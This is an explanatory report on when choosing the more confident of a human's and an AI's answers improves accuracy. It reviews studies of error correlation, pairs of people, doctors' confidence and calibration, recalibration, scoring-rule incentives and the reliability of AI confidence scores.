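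Shared evidence also affects how much improving calibration helps. Nalisnick and colleagues adjusted the calibration of an image classifier and combined each version with people's labels for the same images, using Kerrigan and colleagues' method. The best-calibrated version never produced the best combination. They also prove that if an AI reports the exact probability of each label given the image, using this method to add an informative human judgment of the same image makes the probabilities wrong. For instance, if the AI correctly reports 80% and the method treats the human's agreement as independent evidence that triples the odds, the combined probability is 92%.

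### How shared errors limit the gain

Error correlation is the degree to which the human and the AI are wrong on the same cases. The higher it is, the less any method of choosing between their answers can gain. Suppose each is right on 80% of two-option questions. With an error correlation of 0, they are both wrong on 4% of cases and disagree on 32%, so picking the correct answer every time they disagree would give 96% accuracy. With a correlation of 0.8, they are both wrong on 16.8% and disagree on 6.4%, so the same perfect choices would give 83.2%.

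A low error correlation leaves room for improvement, but it doesn't guarantee that the more confident party will be right. The error correlation is 0.19 in both versions of the 35-patient example, yet the rule loses five cases in one version and gains one case in the other.

Steyvers and colleagues were the first to work out how correlation limits human-AI pairs in particular. To do this, they created ImageNet-16H by taking 1,200 photographs in 16 categories, such as bears, clocks and trucks, and distorting each at four noise levels to make 4,800 images. They had 145 people classify 200 images each and rate their confidence as low, medium or high, so every image had at least six human answers. Five image classifiers labeled the same images, and each classifier had four versions, which differed in how much they had been trained on noisy pictures.

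People and classifiers often failed on different images. On some images, all six people had low confidence and at most one was right, while at least four of the five classifiers were right. On others, all six people were right with high confidence, but at most one classifier was right.

In the researchers' model, each party has an underlying score for every possible label. The correct label's score is higher on average, but random noise can push another label's score above it. The noise in the human's scores can be correlated with the noise in the AI's. The model estimates this correlation from images with known labels and uses it to predict the labels of new images.

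This correlation between scores is a different quantity from error correlation, though both rise when the parties find the same images misleading. Let h and m be how far the correct label stands out from the noise for the human and for the AI. If ρ is the correlation between their noise, the strength of the combined signal, r, is given by

r² = (h² + m² − 2ρhm) / (1 − ρ²)

For equally good parties this becomes 2h²/(1 + ρ), so a second party doubles r² when ρ is 0 and adds nothing when ρ is 1. If the parties are unequal, the weaker one adds nothing when its signal is exactly ρ times as strong as the other's. For example, if ρ is 0.4 and the human is right on 80% of two-option questions, an AI that is right on 63% adds nothing, even though 63% is well above chance. In Kong and colleagues' terms, the human already has all of that AI's evidence.

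Steyvers and colleagues use "complementarity" more strictly, to mean that a human-AI pair beats both a pair of humans and a pair of AIs. This requires the human and the AI to be close in accuracy, and the allowable gap shrinks as ρ rises. The table applies their formula to a two-option question and a human who is right 75% of the time, using their correlations of 0.62 between two humans and 0.71 between two classifiers.

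| Correlation between human and AI scores | AI accuracies at which the human-AI pair beats both other pairs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 63% to 95% |
| 0.2 | 68% to 87% |
| 0.4 | 72% to 81% |

The experiment showed a similarly narrow band across 320 comparisons with different classifiers, training and noise levels. Pairing a person with AlexNet, the weakest classifier, didn't always beat pairing two people.

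Including confidence made these combinations more accurate. On the noisiest images, combining only the two parties' answers gave 63.6% accuracy. Adding the classifier's scores raised this to 70.7%, and adding the human's ratings as well raised it to 72.2%. The combination model can choose a label that neither party gave, so these figures don't measure the accuracy of the higher-confidence rule.

The same pattern appears when nobody reports confidence. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) settle each disagreement between a human and an AI by asking a second human. They calculate that this method can beat both the AI alone and a majority vote of three humans when the human and the AI have similar accuracy and don't agree too often. When the human's decisions are highly correlated with the AI's, the method can't beat both, whatever their accuracies.

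Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, claim an exact limit on error correlation, above which no method based on confidence can beat the better party. Their formulas can't be right as they stand, because they give a combined accuracy of 75% for two parties who guess by flipping coins, with uncorrelated errors and uninformative confidence. No combination of coin flips can exceed 50%. Their bounds are therefore not a sound basis for deciding whether a human and an AI are worth combining.

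### How often people and current AI systems make the same mistakes

Estimates of the correlation between human and AI errors vary widely between tasks. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* compares human predictions with those of GPT-5 models. The correlation was 0.22 for predictions of effect sizes in 43 social science experiments and 0.96 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events.

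The higher figure may be misleading, because the outcomes can make forecasting errors look correlated. Two people who know nothing and always answer 50% will be off by the same amount in the same direction on every yes-or-no question, so their errors have a correlation of 1. The human forecasts also had a mean squared error of 0.51, about twice what always answering 50% would give on such questions, which suggests a problem with the data or the scoring.

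Language models seem to share more errors with each other than with people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini models on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The evidence from medical diagnosis is clearer because it doesn't depend on comparing probabilities with yes-or-no outcomes. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), Zöller, Berger and colleagues gave five language models 2,133 written cases that physicians had also diagnosed. Two models agreed more than a model and a physician did, especially when both were wrong.

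Each party also listed some correct diagnoses that the other missed. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list of five, an individual physician included it in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on the model. When a physician missed it, the models included it in 31% to 51% of cases. The models were from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may miss fewer diagnoses that a physician would include. With thousands of possible diagnoses, the two parties can also disagree and both be wrong, and then choosing between their answers doesn't help.

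Prompting a model to think differently from people does not reliably reduce shared errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* tests several such prompts, and the correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task. In that combination, a prompt for contrarian reasoning about the social science experiments lowered the correlation from 0.22 to −0.34. The model's own predictions became less accurate, but combining them with the human predictions reduced the squared error by 6% compared with the human predictions alone, up from 3% with the ordinary prompt.

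## What did the rule do for pairs of people?

The higher-confidence rule comes from experiments on pairs of people. When the two had similar ability and most people could get the questions right, the rule was two or three percentage points more accurate than the better member. It was less accurate than the better member when the other member was much weaker, or when the questions misled most people.

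### Pairs who talked to each other

Bahrami and colleagues ran four experiments to test their model of joint decisions. Two people judged which of two brief displays contained the target, a striped patch with slightly higher contrast than the others. They answered separately, then discussed any disagreement until they settled on a joint answer.

In the first experiment, the 15 pairs outperformed their better member. The weaker member of each pair had more than half the stronger one's sensitivity. In the second, with 11 pairs, the researchers secretly added visual noise to one person's display on some trials and to both on others. Pairs outperformed their better member when the two displays were equally clear or equally noisy, but not when only one was noisy. When one person's sensitivity was below 40% of the other's, the pair usually did worse than the better member. The line fitted to these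 results puts the break-even ratio at about 0.43, close to the model's prediction of 0.41.

The other two experiments separated the effect of talking from the effect of feedback. Fourteen pairs who could exchange only their answers did no better than their better member, even though they learned after every trial who had been right. Eleven pairs who could talk but never learned who had been right still did better than their better member. The researchers concluded that people were telling each other how sure they were on each trial. They inferred this from the pairs' accuracy, so it remained unclear whether simply comparing confidence ratings would work as well.

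### Pairs who never met

Koriat tested this without conversation. Students did nearly the same visual task alone and rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. He then grouped 38 of them into 19 pairs of similar accuracy, put their confidence on a common scale and took the more confident answer on each of 256 trials. These answers were more accurate than the better member's in 18 of the 19 pairs, and using the raw confidence ratings gave the same pattern. Adding a third person to each pair raised accuracy from 69.9% to 71.9%.

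Another 60 students judged which of two European countries had the larger area or the larger population. The rule again beat the better member of the pair.

Confidence only weakly indicated which member of a pair was right, but that was enough to produce these gains. In the visual task, the members of a pair disagreed on about 99 of the 256 trials. The difference in accuracy between the more and less confident answers implies that the more confident member was right in about 56% of those disagreements. The more accurate member overall was right in only about 51%, because Koriat had paired people with very similar accuracy. In the geography tasks, the more confident member was right in about 60% of disagreements on population and 63% on area.

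### Questions that mislead most people

Koriat then reanalysed earlier experiments that had deliberately included misleading questions. In one, people judged which of two irregular lines was longer or which of two shapes was larger. In another, they answered general-knowledge questions. He separated the questions most people got right from those most people got wrong.

| Questions | Better member | More confident answer | Less confident answer |
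|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast task | 67.8% | 69.9% | 64.9% |
| Country areas | 78.4% | 81.4% | 74.9% |
| Country populations | 79.7% | 82.0% | 77.1% |
| Lines most people got right | 81.6% | 85.0% | 77.1% |
| Shapes most people got right | 83.3% | 86.7% | 81.3% |
| General knowledge most people got right | 80.6% | 85.6% | 74.7% |
| Lines most people got wrong | 25.0% | 17.1% | 34.2% |
| Shapes most people got wrong | 28.1% | 22.5% | 29.7% |
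| General knowledge most people got wrong | 23.1% | 19.2% | 26.5% |

On the misleading questions, the less confident member was right more often. For lines and shapes together, the less confident answer was right 31.9% of the time and the more confident answer 19.9%, which is worse than even the weaker member's 25.2%. On misleading general-knowledge questions, the rule did worse than the better member, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

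The rule's overall effect depends on how common misleading questions are. With lines and shapes, the rule gained 3.4 points over the better member of the pair on ordinary questions and lost 6.7 on misleading ones. At those rates, it would stop helping overall once about a third of the questions were misleading. Koriat expects misleading questions to be much rarer than that among questions drawn at random from a subject.

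Switching to the less confident answer would help only if somebody could identify the misleading questions beforehand. The Psychologist reported that Ralph Hertwig, commenting on the results, asked whether people could use any cues to spot such questions.

### Why confidence follows the popular answer

Koriat's explanation is that people are more confident in answers that are more widely shared. He assumes that people with similar experience draw on a common pool of clues about a question. Each person samples a few clues, chooses the answer that most of those clues support, and feels more confident the more consistently the clues support it.

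Suppose that 70% of the clues about Australia's capital point to Sydney, and each person thinks of three at random and gives the answer that most of them point to. About 78% of people will then answer "Sydney". All three clues agree for 44% of the people who say "Sydney", but for only 13% of those who correctly say "Canberra". If people are more confident when all their clues agree, then when two people disagree and one is more confident, the more confident person will be the one who says "Sydney" about 84% of the time.

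The same sampling makes confidence useful when most clues point to the truth. If 70% of the clues pointed to Canberra, the more confident person would be right in 84% of those disagreements. Confidence usually goes with accuracy because common knowledge is usually right, and people have no separate sense of when it's wrong.

The explanation also implies that two people should gain more when they sample different clues. Koriat found larger gains in pairs who agreed less often. He also asked 50 students to judge the lines and shapes twice, a week apart, and compared the more confident of each student's two answers with the less confident one. On questions that most people got right, the more confident answers were 2.7 points more accurate, but the difference was 6.6 points when the two answers came from different people. The correlation between a student's two sets of decisions was 0.63, compared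 with 0.02 between those of two different people.

Discussion doesn't reliably correct a shared misconception. Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, brought 80 real pairs together. Half compared lines, and half judged geographical statements such as "Lima is west of Miami", which is false. On misleading questions, people were right 34% of the time alone, and the more confident of a pair's two answers was right 31% of the time. The answers that pairs agreed on after talking were even less accurate, at about the weaker member's 28%.

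Talking also made people more confident in their mistakes. When pairs gave a wrong joint answer on the misleading lines, their average confidence rose from 72% to 80%. When the geography participants later answered alone again, their accuracy on the misleading statements fell from 34% to 26%.

Reasoning problems may be different, because people can sometimes demonstrate that an answer is correct. Koriat cites experiments by Trouche and colleagues in which groups tended to adopt the correct answer if any member had it, even when that member was less confident than someone who was wrong.

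### When one person is much better than the other

The real pairs in Koriat's later experiments signed up without being matched for accuracy. On the questions that most people got right, the rule was less accurate than the pairs' better members, who scored 86.5%. Some of that gap may reflect luck, because the "better member" was whoever scored higher on a small set of questions.

Bang and colleagues studied unequal ability more directly. In their data, 29 pairs of men, mostly friends, did 256 trials of the contrast task. Each man showed his confidence by moving a marker up to five steps towards his answer. If the two disagreed, the computer picked one at random to decide for both. Fourteen pairs could see only each other's answers and confidence, while the other 15 could also talk. All the pairs then learned the right answer. The researchers compared the pairs' joint decisions with those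 the higher-confidence rule would have produced.

The second column below translates the sensitivity ratios into accuracy, for contrasts at which the stronger member is right 80% of the time.

| Weaker member's sensitivity, as a share of the stronger's | Weaker member's accuracy | Rule compared with the better member | Pair's own decisions compared with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 75% to 80% | More accurate | About the same |
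| 0.6 to 0.8 | 69% to 75% | More accurate | More accurate |
| Below 0.6 | Under 69% | Less accurate | More accurate |

These boundaries are approximate because they come from lines fitted to 29 scattered points. Similarity in sensitivity explained about half of the variation in how well the rule did. The break-even ratio of 0.6 is higher than the 0.41 in Bahrami and colleagues' model, which describes the best case, where people know exactly how noisy their own perception is. Following whichever man answered faster, rather than whichever was more confident, beat the better member in only five pairs.

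The pairs' own decisions had an advantage over the rule because the men could discount confidence that wasn't credible, while the rule always gives both men's confidence the same weight. The pairs tended to side with the man whose confidence better separated his right answers from his wrong ones, and differences in this ability explained about a third of the variation in whose answer prevailed. Being able to talk made no measurable difference, so seeing a partner's confidence and learning who was right may have been enough.

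Bang and colleagues think normalising helped similar pairs because those partners used the scale too differently, and normalising removed differences that were only habit. They think it hurt dissimilar pairs because those partners used the scale too similarly, and normalising removed what little difference there was. The formula they print subtracts the same average from both men's reports, which couldn't change who was more confident. So they presumably normalised each man's reports separately, as Koriat did.

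Doctors also need to be similarly accurate for the rule to help. In 2016, Ralf Kurvers and colleagues used more than 20,000 breast and skin cancer diagnoses by over 140 doctors to simulate groups that followed either their most confident member or the majority. According to *Diagnoses*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the study, these groups could beat their best doctor only when their members were similarly accurate. If accuracy differed too much, combining their decisions made the diagnoses worse. This was true across different group sizes and different levels of ability in the best doctor.

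*Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* (2018) reports the same pattern for X-rays and MRI scans of the spine. Groups were still more accurate than the average reader, so the paper recommends combining readings when the accuracy of each reader is unknown.

Even when two doctors are similarly accurate, choosing the more confident one's diagnosis helps only if doctors tend to be more confident when they're right. *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (2024) examined two sets of diagnoses by general practitioners. More confident diagnoses were more often right when the doctors read written cases, but not when they saw actors playing patients.

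### Confident partners who are no more accurate

Some people are more confident than others whatever the task. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2026), in *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, call this trait confidence. They cite earlier work in which the more confident partner could dominate joint decisions without being more likely to be right, a weakness the raw rule shares.

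Their own experiment put 210 people into 105 pairs and gave them general-knowledge tests. In one condition, people saw their partner's answer and confidence rating before answering again. In another, they talked and agreed on an answer. Pairs with at least one habitually confident member improved more from talking than from seeing ratings, after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability. Pairs of habitually unconfident people benefited equally from both. A possible reason is that conversation lets people ask why their partner is so sure, which they can't learn from a rating.

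Partners' confidence also quickly became more similar within individual decisions. Greater convergence predicted larger gains in accuracy when people saw only ratings, but not when they talked.

*A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment in which working together increased decision errors more for overconfident pairs than for underconfident or well-calibrated pairs.

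Confidence is a much better guide when it comes from having better evidence. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, asked pairs to identify a suspect from nine photographs. Each person had a facial composite that the other couldn't see, and on most trials one was a good likeness and the other a poor one. In a pilot study where people worked alone, those with good likenesses picked the right face 73% of the time and averaged 71% confidence in those choices. Those with poor likenesses picked a wrong face 93% of the time, but averaged only 38% confidence in those choices. In the main experiment, the person with the better evidence tended to be more confident and to persuade the other. The two took turns having the better composite.

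### What carries over to a person and an AI

A human and an AI also need to be similarly accurate, because the rule helps only if it is right in more of their disagreements than the more accurate of the two. The more confident members of Koriat's pairs were right in 56% to 63% of disagreements on ordinary questions. That would be just enough for the evenly matched human committees and AI described earlier, where the rule needed over 55%, but far too little where the AI was 19 points more accurate and the rule needed over 76%. Psychologists can match people by accuracy before pairing them, but an organisation usually has to work with the staff and the AI it has.

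A shared sense of the confidence scale is harder to achieve between a person and an AI. Two people start with roughly the same idea of what "80% sure" means and can adjust to each other as they work. An AI's score may come from a different kind of calculation, and a fixed model's scale won't change to match its partner's. Comparing raw confidence is therefore less likely to work for a person and an AI than for Koriat's students.

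Koriat's reversal depends on both parties relying on the same misleading clues, and an AI may not use those clues. An image classifier that measures the lines should not be misled by an illusion that fools most people. A language model trained on human writing could learn some of the same misconceptions people have, so the risk of a reversal depends on the system and the task.

The rule can choose the answer of a person who holds a misconception over that of an AI that doesn't. Koriat's participants averaged about 80% confidence on the misleading geography statements, although they were right only 34% of the time. If an AI were right on 75% of those statements and reported 75% confidence, the rule would usually choose the person's answer when they disagreed. Recalibrating the person's confidence on a mixture of questions wouldn't fully solve this, because it would convert 80% confidence to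 the same estimated accuracy for misleading and ordinary statements.

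## How well does human confidence track being right?

People's confidence usually carries some information about whether they are right. Choosing the more confident decision can still lead to mistakes if a person is generally overconfident or underconfident, if her confidence is barely higher when she is right than when she is wrong, or if different people use the same confidence scale differently.

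### What recalibration can and can't repair

When the more confident answer is chosen, an overconfident person wins too many disagreements with the AI and an underconfident person wins too few. Suppose an AI always reports 65% confidence and is right on 65% of two-option questions, whatever the person says. Two people are each right 60% of the time overall, and each reports 90% confidence on half of the questions and 70% on the rest.

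| Person | Right when reporting 90% | Right when reporting 70% | Rule with raw reports | Rule after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 70% | 50% | 60% | 67.5% |
| Weak discrimination | 60% | 60% | 60% | 65% |

With raw reports, the rule always follows the person, because even her lower report is above the AI's 65%. Recalibration turns the overconfident person's 90% into 70% and her 70% into 50%. The rule then follows her on the first half of the questions and the AI on the second, which is more accurate than following either one throughout. For the person with weak discrimination, recalibration turns both reports into 60%, so the rule always follows the AI. This stops her confidence from lowering accuracy, but no relabelling of her reports can identify which of her answers should be chosen over the AI's.

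People who are equally accurate can also report different levels of confidence. Suppose two radiologists are each right about 80% of the time on a certain kind of scan, but one reports 95% confidence and the other 70%. If the AI reports 85%, the rule selects the first radiologist's decision over the AI's, but the AI's over the second radiologist's, so the outcome depends on who is on duty. Recalibration fixes this only if each radiologist has a separate conversion table. At 200 graded cases per person, a department of 20 would need 4,000 cases.

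One table per person may not be enough. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) compared the certainty phrases in 2,662 chest X-ray reports from a Boston hospital with CT scans of the same patients. Calibration varied by radiologist and by condition. For a collapsed area of lung, the analysis suggested that radiologists should sometimes write "may" instead of "absent".

Confidence also depends partly on personal traits. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2025), 121 people predicted share prices from summaries of company earnings calls. Simple models using only the participants' personal traits, and nothing about the question, correctly classified their confidence as high or low about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

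### Overconfidence and difficulty

Overconfidence in probability forecasts was already known by 1982, when Fischer tested ways to reduce it in *Scoring-rule feedback and the overconfidence syndrome in subjective probability forecasting*. In a recent experiment, reported in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that pictures of white blood cells showed blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. They were right about 70% of the time, yet almost half of the probabilities they gave were at most 10% or at least 90%. According to a curve fitted to their answers, when a typical participant said 90%, the real chance was about two in three.

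People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists have known since the 1970s and call the hard-easy effect. It appears when confidence changes less than accuracy as questions get harder. For example, a person might average 75% confidence on every set of questions but get 90% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right. On an even mix of the two, she would look perfectly calibrated because her accuracy would also average 75%.

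Hard questions make up a larger share of the cases where the rule is used, because disagreements are more common on them. If an AI is as accurate as this person on each set of questions, and their errors are independent within each set, they disagree on 18% of the easy questions and 48% of the hard ones. Nearly three-quarters of their disagreements are then on the hard questions, where she is overconfident.

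Less skilled people find the same questions harder and tend to be more overconfident. Helm, Baroz and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy and metacognition in dermatology*, asked dermatologists, residents and medical students to choose among three diagnoses for each of 50 photographs. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 6.3 percentage points among the dermatologists, 5.5 among the residents and 14.8 among the students.

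The students' confidence was also poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Helm and colleagues measured this with gamma, which is similar to AUROC but leaves out pairs of answers with equal confidence. The dermatologists' average gamma was 0.35, which means that when a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the right answer had the higher confidence about 68% of the time. The figure was about 62% for residents and 54% for students, and the students' figure is little better than chance.

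### What experts' confidence reveals

Experts are usually more accurate when they feel more confident. *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience* (Cartocci, Luschi and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2,445 evaluations of pigmented facial lesions by 157 dermatologists and residents. *Performance of an artificial intelligence system versus endoscopists for interrogation of scars* covers 396 assessments of scars left by the removal of growths from the bowel. *Distinguishing benign and malignant myxoid soft tissue tumors* covers 100 readings of MRI scans by two radiologists.

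| Task | Accuracy at high confidence | Accuracy at lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Facial lesions, malignant or not | 78.1% | 65.9% if uncertain, 61.4% if not confident |
| Scars in the bowel | 86.3% | 67.2% |
| Soft-tissue tumors | 96% | 66% |

These gaps are useful, but confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones less well than they suggest. The counts imply an AUROC of 0.63 for the endoscopists and 0.65 for the radiologists. The radiologists were almost always right when confident, but they were confident in only 26 of their 100 readings. The other 74 all received the same lower rating, so the two-level scale can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones among them.

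The same confidence label can also correspond to different accuracy depending on who uses it. In the bowel study, expert endoscopists were right 91.6% of the time when they reported high confidence, compared with 78.2% for the others. Accuracy varied less in the facial lesion study, where confident answers were right 76% to 80% of the time at every level of experience. But doctors in that study with more than eight years' experience felt confident in 64.5% of cases, compared with 28% for those with less than one year.

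Other readers' confidence tracked accuracy less closely. In *Improvement of Breast Cancer Detection Using Dual-Layer Spectral CT*, the correlation between certainty and being right was only 0.20 to 0.24, depending on the type of image. In *An Assessment of PI-RADS v2.1*, three readers of prostate MRI scans had a median confidence of 8.33 when right and 6.83 when wrong, so they were usually fairly confident even when wrong.

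Calibration may affect how much experts gain from an AI. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) examined 227 radiologists who gave probabilities for 15 chest X-ray findings and were right 90.1% of the time unaided. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer to their accuracy improved more with AI. Being one standard deviation better calibrated was associated with an extra gain of 0.49 percentage points, nearly as large as the average gain of 0.52.

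The radiologists made the final decisions themselves, so this is only indirect evidence about the rule. Also, in Martin's measure, overconfidence on hard cases can cancel out underconfidence on easy ones. When he used expected calibration error instead, the association was smaller and could have been due to chance.

### Confidence in the cases that matter

Human confidence can be much less informative than usual when the human and the AI disagree. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, Maron, Utikal and colleagues (2020) gave 12 dermatologists 100 skin images each, half of them melanomas. The dermatologists were right 65% of the time working alone, and an image classifier was right 82%.

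| Cases | Dermatologists right | Dermatologists' average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier agreed | About 87% | 67.0% |
| Classifier disagreed | About 27% | 61.7% |

The dermatologists' accuracy was 60 points lower when they disagreed with the classifier, but their confidence was only 5 points lower. Disagreement with a strong classifier is evidence of a mistake, but the dermatologists couldn't take it into account because they rated their confidence before seeing the classifier's answer.

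In cases where the dermatologists and the classifier disagreed, the dermatologists averaged 63.2% confidence when they were right and 60.8% when they were wrong. The classifier averaged 65.4% when right and 32.9% when wrong. Comparing their confidence would therefore have worked mainly because the classifier was much less confident when it was wrong. The dermatologists' confidence would have served as a nearly fixed threshold. An organisation with enough records could recalibrate people's confidence using only past disagreements. This would account for people's lower accuracy in those cases, which a table based on all cases doesn't show.

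### How asking for confidence changes it

People's confidence in their answers depends heavily on whether they have seen the AI's answer. Maron and colleagues later showed the dermatologists the same images with the classifier's answers. When the classifier's answer matched theirs, their average confidence rose from 67% to 79%. When it differed, their confidence fell from 62% to 44%. It fell from 63% to 48% even when the dermatologist had been right and the classifier wrong. Confidence collected after people see the AI's answer would therefore bias the comparison towards the AI even when the person is right and the AI is wrong.

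People's confidence can also change without a change in their answer. After seeing an AI's output, the radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* changed their confidence in 19.2% of mammogram readings but their classification in only 9.7%. No group reread the images without AI, so some of these changes may come from looking twice.

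The wording of a case also affects how confident people are. Takayanagi and colleagues rewrote each company summary in a positive, neutral or negative tone while keeping the facts the same. People were more confident after reading the positive or negative version than after reading the neutral one.

Having worked with an AI can make people's calibration better or worse, depending on how the AI's confidence compares with their accuracy. In the income-prediction experiment by Li and colleagues, people's self-confidence moved towards the AI's. The AI was right 80% of the time and averaged 80.4% confidence, while the participants were right only 64% of the time. During the block with the AI, 201 of the 270 participants were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving closer to its confidence made them more overconfident.

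Before working with the AI, more accurate participants tended to be slightly more confident, with a correlation of 0.17. The correlation fell to 0.06 while they worked with the AI and to 0.03 afterwards. In one group, the joint decision was whichever answer had the higher confidence, the participant's or the AI's. Participants in that group with worse calibration had less accurate joint decisions.

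Suppose a person is right 64% of the time and an AI is right 80% of the time. If the alignment left the rule no better than a coin flip at choosing between them, its expected accuracy would be 72%, 8 points lower than always following the AI. A table made before people met the AI to convert their confidence into accuracy wouldn't prevent this, because a stated confidence of 80% would no longer correspond to the same accuracy.

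In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025), 22 endoscopists judged 96 videos of the esophagus with and without AI. Those who lost the AI's help in the second round became less confident but no less accurate. So recalibration has to use cases judged under the same working conditions as the ones the rule will decide.

Aligning with an AI's confidence can help when the AI is less certain than the people watching it. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration*, some novices practised with an AI that was 94% accurate but reported cautious probabilities. When they later worked alone, their reports of 90% corresponded to a real chance of about 77%, up from about two in three. Novices who saw the same AI with well-calibrated, mostly near-certain probabilities did not improve in this way. The cautious display made people's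 reports less extreme, but there was no clear evidence that it improved their discrimination more than the other displays did.

### Choosing a scale

A finer scale produces fewer ties but needs more data to recalibrate. The table compares the earlier example, 200 graded cases spread evenly over ten bins, with two coarser scales. The last column assumes that the person and the AI use every level equally often and independently of each other.

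| Scale | Cases per level | Standard error of an accuracy near 80% | Comparisons that tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three levels | 67 | 4.9 points | 33% |
| Four levels | 50 | 5.7 points | 25% |
| Percentages in ten bins | 20 | 8.9 points | 10% |

A confidence scale with three or four levels is reasonable when graded cases are scarce, especially if people can't make finer distinctions. On the facial lesions, "uncertain" and "not confident" answers differed in accuracy by only 4.5 points. But a "medium" rating can't be compared with an AI's 80% until someone has measured how often "medium" answers are right. A percentage can be compared immediately, though it may look more precise than it is. Some of the novices who judged blood cells used the whole percentage range, while others repeatedly gave a few near-certain values.

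A percentage scale for confidence should start at the accuracy of a guess, which is 50% with two options. Helm and colleagues started theirs at 33% because they offered three diagnoses. Maron and colleagues used a scale from 0 for "very uncertain" to 10 for "very certain". Their dermatologists' average confidence, expressed as a percentage, was 65.0%, the same as their accuracy. This match doesn't show that they were well calibrated, because a dermatologist who was purely guessing might have reported 0 but would be right half the time. If 0 meant 50% and 10 meant 100%, the same ratings would average 82.5%, and the dermatologists would be overconfident by 17.5 points.

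Collecting confidence as percentages, and grouping them into three or four levels while graded cases are few, is usually safest. Percentages can be regrouped into finer levels as the records grow, which isn't possible with answers recorded only as "medium."

### When people want their answer to win

Someone who knows the higher-confidence rule and wants their decision to prevail should report 100% confidence every time. Li and colleagues mention this motive as a possible reason people raise their confidence under the rule, but their experiment couldn't separate it from other causes.

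One remedy is to charge people for inaccurate confidence. Under a squared-error penalty, also called the Brier score, a person who reports a probability of r pays (1 − r)² if she is right and r² if she is wrong. Suppose she believes she has a 70% chance of being right. Reporting 1.0 costs nothing if she is right and 1 if she is wrong, for an average of 0.30. Reporting 0.7 costs 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. For any true belief p, the average penalty is:

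p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

The first part is the same whatever she reports, and the second is zero only if she reports p. So if she cares only about the penalty, her best choice is to report honestly.

Reporting her true confidence is no longer a doctor's best choice if having her answer chosen brings its own reward, such as status or control over a patient's treatment. A small exaggeration adds little to her average penalty, because the increase is proportional to the square of the exaggeration. Suppose she is 70% confident, the penalty is $100 times the squared error, and having her answer chosen over the AI's is worth $10 to her. She expects the AI to disagree, with a confidence equally likely to be anywhere between 50% and 100%. Reporting 80% instead of 70% raises her chance of winning from 40% to 60%, which is worth $2, and adds only $1 to her average penalty. Her best report is 80%, but if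 winning were worth $30 or more, it would be 100%.

A larger penalty reduces the temptation, but the reports may still be distorted. *Lossed in translation* notes that the squared-error rule assumes people are neutral about risk, when many are not. Risk-averse people move their reports away from 0 and 1, and too many reports are exactly one half. A system that compares these reports with the AI's confidence would then treat people as less sure than they are and follow the AI too often.

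Researchers often try to avoid this by using the score to set the chance of winning a fixed prize. *Replication* (2025), the registration of a repeat experiment, cites a 2022 finding by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson that this method also systematically distorts reports.

Paying people to be honest also can't correct a sincere mistake about their own accuracy. In the final phase, the novices who judged blood cells could win a $4 bonus, and their chance of winning depended on their squared error. Almost half of the reports were still extreme in the two groups that didn't see the cautious AI. *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) found no improvement in calibration even when people received a score after every answer and a summary of their overconfidence after every block.

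Benson and Önkal had more success in an older experiment, described in *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*. People made 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Giving them feedback about their calibration improved it, with all of the improvement coming between the second and third sessions. Telling them only the outcomes did very little.

Recalibration can correct for consistent exaggeration, since a person who always adds 10 points to her confidence is as easy to correct as one who is sincerely overconfident by 10 points. It can't help with someone who reports 100% on everything, because all her answers then have the same reported confidence.

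## How far can an AI's confidence be trusted when the cases change?

An AI's confidence is known to be accurate only for cases like those it has been checked on. If a hospital buys a new scanner or starts screening a different group of patients, the AI may stay just as confident while getting more answers wrong. Researchers call such a change in cases distribution shift. It's a particular problem for the higher-confidence rule because it rarely affects the AI and the human equally.

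### Where an AI's confidence comes from

An image classifier produces a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer. A formula called softmax converts these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. For example, logits of 2 for "malignant" and 0 for "benign" become 88% and 12%. Nothing in the formula makes these numbers match how often the classifier is right, even though they look like probabilities.

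A language model can also state its confidence when asked, even if the company behind it doesn't release the model's internal probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to answer multiple-choice questions and give a probability from 0 to 100 that each answer was right. The timing of the request matters. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the confidence that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave before solving maths problems had an AUROC of 0.500, no better than chance, compared with 0.791 for the confidence it gave afterwards.

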